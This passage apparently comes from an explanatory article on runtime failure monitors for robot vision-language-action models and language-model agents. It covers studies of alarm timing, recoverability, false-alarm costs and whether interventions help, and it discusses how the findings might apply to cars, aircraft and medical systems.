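An alarm is in time if $T$ plus the delay before the response starts is no later than $H$. The horizon depends on both the situation and the response. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, and the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared. An automatic brake that reacts in 0.3 seconds needs about 18 metres to stop the car, so the alarm can come up to 1.6 seconds after the pedestrian appears. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 35 metres, so the alarm must come within 0.4 seconds.

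### How monitors for robot models work

Some monitors read the VLA model's internal features. SAFE, by Gu and colleagues, trains a small classifier on activations from successful and failed runs. Other monitors sample several batches of actions from the model for the same image and measure how much the batches differ.

A third approach is to look for progress. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, fit a linear formula that estimates from the activations what share of the task remains, $\hat{\zeta}_t$. It needs only successful runs for training. If successful runs last $\mu$ steps on average, the suspicion score is

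$$s_t = \hat{\zeta}_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

For example, if $\mu$ is 100, then 40% of the task should remain at step 60. If the probe estimates that 75% remains, the score is 0.35.

In simulation, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, this monitor had caught none of the failures a quarter of the way through the run, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end. Its average detection time was 0.60, compared with 0.53 to 0.75 for the other monitors. These averages leave out missed failures, so a monitor can look fast if it catches only the failures that show early.

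### Replaying runs with and without an intervention

RESCUE tests what would have happened if the robot had responded differently. The researchers ran two VLA models, OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$, on simulated tasks and saved the complete state of the robot and its surroundings every 8 or 10 steps. They restored each saved state of interest several times, added small random disturbances to the arm's movements, and let the run finish. The robot carried on in some replays and in others first followed a fixed recovery routine, pausing, sometimes lowering and releasing the object, and then drawing back. They ran 1,562 original episodes, of which 262 failed, and 128,340 replays.

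They counted a state as recoverable only if the replays gave good evidence of at least a 50% chance of success. With 16 replays, at least ten had to succeed.

OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times on the altered tasks of the LIBERO-Plus benchmark. When the robot simply carried on, only 14 of those failures had any recoverable state. In these 14, the median horizon, the last step from which the robot could recover, was step 44 of 220. Where an object later fell, the horizon came a median of 34 steps before the fall, so a monitor that waited for a visible drop would usually be too late.

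The recovery routine raised the number of failures with a recoverable state from 14 to 33. When both responses had a horizon, the routine's was later by a median of 40 steps. But the routine didn't help $\pi_{0.5}$, which had a recoverable state in 25 of 55 failures with either response. It made things worse for two deliberately weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT.

Under the "carry on" response, every real monitor raised its alarm after the horizon in more than half of the failures that had both an alarm and a horizon. The horizon often came early, so a late alarm doesn't necessarily mean the monitor is bad. For OpenVLA-OFT, an alarm at a random moment would also have been late in about 73% of recoverable failures.

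### Whether acting on the alarm pays

RESCUE also calculates whether it is worth stopping the robot, resetting the scene and starting again. It assigns a penalty of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to the time a typical successful run takes. Stopping a run that would have failed saves only the remaining time, because the scene needs a reset anyway, while stopping a run that would have succeeded adds a reset and a new attempt.

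Let $p$ be the share of runs that fail, $R$ the monitor's recall, $S$ the saving from each failure it stops and $F$ the cost of each false alarm. The monitor pays for itself only if its false-alarm rate is below

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{R\,S}{F}$$

One simple monitor raises an alarm when the robot's gripper hasn't moved more than a centimetre for too long. It caught 88% of failures on OpenVLA-OFT, but on average it raised the alarm at step 133 and saved only 87 steps. The table applies RESCUE's figures to 1,000 attempts.

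| | Runs | Effect per run | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures stopped early | 121 | saves 0.09 | saves 11 |
| Good runs interrupted | 63 | costs 1.24 | costs 78 |

The actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%, above the break-even rate of 1.0%. Even a detector that recognised every failure at step zero would break even only at a rate of about 3% or lower. For $\pi_{0.5}$ the limit was slightly above 2%.

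None of the monitors clearly beat never intervening on the two main sets of tests. Sending the robot into the recovery routine instead of resetting the scene cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but didn't produce a clear benefit. The monitor modelled on SAFE saved money in three of six tests on the weakened robots, which failed more often.

These results depend heavily on how much harm a failure does. In RESCUE's model, a failed run wastes time but breaks nothing. If each failure also did damage equivalent to about 0.6 of a reset, and the alarm always came before the damage, the monitor in the table would break even. The results are therefore strong evidence against stopping a robot to save a few seconds, but weak evidence against stopping one that might hurt somebody.

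### Why good detection scores were misleading

The SAFE-style monitor ranked failures well, but its threshold didn't transfer to new tasks. The researchers set the threshold to give 5% false alarms on validation runs. On tasks held out from the monitor's training, one version interrupted an average of 26.5% of good runs across three trained copies.

Run length also distorted the scores. Every failed run in RESCUE reached the 220-step limit, while successful runs ended sooner, so a score that measured only run length separated failures from successes perfectly (AUROC 1.000). It would be useless as a warning because it identifies a failure only once the run has gone on too long. When the researchers restricted the gripper-movement monitor to the early part of each task, its AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637. The progress probe may also benefit from run length, because its formula raises the score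 as time passes.

A monitor for software agents can get an inflated score by learning which software faults are hard to repair, even if it can't tell which of several attempts at the same fault will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore compares successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure. Comparisons between methods should allow each the same number of attempts, since a retry sometimes succeeds by chance.

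### Predicting the risk of the next action

If visible signs come too late, a monitor could judge an action before the robot carries it out. Liu and colleagues do this with ReAP (October 2026), the pair of monitors described in the previous section. They first train a detector to give each camera image a risk score. They then train a predictor that uses the proposed actions and the detector's internal summary of the current image to estimate what the summary will be after those actions. The detector's final layer scores this predicted summary as it would a real one.

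The predictor does use the actions. When the researchers gave it actions from a different run of the same task, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.764 to 0.665. It predicts only a short way ahead, one action for OpenVLA and ten for the other robot models.

To measure timing, a vision-language model marked roughly when each failure began. On OpenVLA, ReAP caught about 61 of 75 failures, and its alarms came on average 8% of a run, or about 43 frames, before the marked start. Another monitor, FIPER, had a higher balanced accuracy (0.808 against 0.770), but its alarms came almost half a run after the failure began. A third monitor, tested on the $\pi_0$ robot model, caught nearly every failure and warned earlier than ReAP, but its figures imply that it interrupted about 93% of successful runs.

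Their main measure gives higher scores to earlier alarms. A failure caught at time $t_i$ in a run of length $T_i$ scores $1 - t_i/T_i$, and a missed failure scores zero. They average these scores over all failures, then average the result with the share of successful runs that had no alarm. ReAP scored highest in all four simulated settings. However, the measure doesn't account for whether the robot could still recover when the alarm came.

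ReAP also monitored a physical robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes. Its average balanced accuracy was 0.804, but its alarms did not affect what the robot did. The experiment therefore shows that ReAP can run in real time and detect failures, but not that it can prevent them. On simulated tasks left out of its training, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.677, barely above the 0.661 of a simple novelty monitor.

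### From standard tasks to altered ones

In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (June 2026), Lee and Har tested how well monitors transfer when the task changes. They set each threshold on 50 successful runs of standard tasks, aiming for 5% false alarms, and used it unchanged on 6,000 runs with moved objects, new surroundings or objects that looked different.

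Their own monitor makes four copies of the robot's network and adds small random changes to each copy's weights. As with an ensemble, disagreement between the copies and the original is a warning sign. By contrast, actions sampled from a single network may differ only because there are several good ways to pick up a cup.

Comparing altered copies gave a higher AUROC than sampling actions in all 12 groups of tasks, averaging 0.866 against 0.814. But on one group with moved objects, its AUROC was only 0.640. In another group, the plate had moved, but the robot put a bowl where the plate had been during training. The monitor caught this failure in the example that Lee and Har show, but if all the copies had learned the same habit, they would agree on the wrong place.

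The performance of a novelty monitor varied even more. When objects changed in appearance, its AUROC was 0.968 on one group of tasks and 0.542 on another. It ranked first in a small test on a physical robot that had learned to pick up a green cup and was then given a black one. On average, Lee and Har's monitor raised its first alarm 56% of the way through a failed run. They didn't test whether the robot could still recover at that point.

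### When the intervention does the harm

An interruption can also ruin a run that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues measured this for language-model agents in *The Intervention Paradox* (2026). A second model predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted a failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the agent's instructions. On a set of research questions, one agent's success rate fell by about 26 percentage points, while another's barely changed.

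If a share $p$ of runs would fail, intervention rescues a share $r$ of those and spoils a share $d$ of the rest, the change in the success rate is

$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

which is positive only if $p > d/(r+d)$. In simulated household tasks, one agent failed 89% of the time. Intervention rescued about 12% of its failures and spoiled about 56% of its successes, so it paid only when more than 82% of runs would fail. The success rate did rise, by 2.8 points in the full test. On easier tasks the same approach did harm. Vasudev and colleagues suggest a trial on 50 tasks before anyone turns such a system on.

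CheckVLA shows that a gentler response can work much better. Its monitor predicts what the camera should show if the current batch of actions is going as planned. If the real image differs too much for too long, the robot model rewrites the rest of the batch. In simulation, this raised the success rate from 61.4% to 68.9% and spoiled only 2.7% of the runs that would have succeeded. Those figures imply that it rescued about 24% of the runs that would have failed, so by the same rule it would raise the success rate whenever more than about 10% of runs would fail without it.

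CheckVLA and RESCUE aren't directly comparable, because they use different tasks and count different losses. But the disruption each response causes probably explains much of the difference. Rewriting a few seconds of movement can leave the rest of the run intact, while a reset discards the whole run.

### What a late alarm is still good for

A late alarm can still save resources. For software agents, *Disentangling Task Difficulty* cites one system that cut the number of steps by 13–26% by predicting failures from partial runs, and another that used 15–20% fewer tokens at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Stopping a run saves resources more easily here than in RESCUE because restarting a program needs no physical reset.

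An alarm that is too late for one machine may still protect the next. In the Phoenix collisions, an alarm from the first Waymo taxi could have warned the second. But a rule that stops the whole fleet after one alarm would be far too sensitive. If 100 robots each do 50 successful runs a day, a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 250 false alarms a day. One alarm is therefore almost no evidence of a shared problem, but 400 in a day would be good evidence if the runs were independent.

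When alarms are used for diagnosis and retraining, lateness hardly matters and false alarms do little harm, because the only response is that a person looks at the recording. An alarm adds something only if the failure would otherwise have gone unnoticed. In RESCUE, the failure would always have been noticed, because the run hit its time limit. If a network missed a pedestrian who happened to step back, there would be no such record, so even an alarm an hour later would help engineers find and fix the error.

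These are good reasons to keep a monitor whose alarms come late, but counting those alarms as harm prevented would overstate its safety gain by including accidents that still happened.

### Cars, aircraft and medical systems

None of these robot studies tested a car, an aircraft or a medical system, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to those systems. RESCUE's limit of about 3% false alarms comes from a robot that fails in 14% of runs, breaks nothing when it fails and is easy to restart. Suppose that one car trip in a million would end in a serious crash, and that preventing the crash is worth 100,000 unnecessary stops. A monitor that always warned in time would then be worth using if it caused fewer than one unnecessary stop per ten trips. If it warned in time for only half of the crashes, the limit would be one per twenty trips.

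Timing matters for aircraft as well as cars. The last-moment warnings in the Tesla crashes came too late for a human driver, although an automatic system might have had slightly more time to respond. An aircraft on approach can usually abandon the landing until quite late, and a false alarm that makes it do so wastes fuel and time. But in the last seconds before touchdown, it may have no safe way to stop relying on a faulty network.

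A network that reads X-rays doesn't change the next patient's image, so its errors don't build up the way a robot's do. There may be hours or days to correct an error, depending on when treatment has to start, and a doctor usually responds to an alarm by reading the image again. Whether the correction comes in time is likely to depend more on the doctor's availability than on the alarm's speed.

Engineers could use RESCUE's method for cars and aircraft by replaying recorded failures in a simulator with different responses. The accuracy of the simulation would limit the accuracy of the results. If the car stops, a driver behind it might brake or swerve, and a recording of the original trip doesn't show which the driver would have done. Researchers can't restore a patient's original state, so they would have to compare similar groups of patients treated with and without the alarm.
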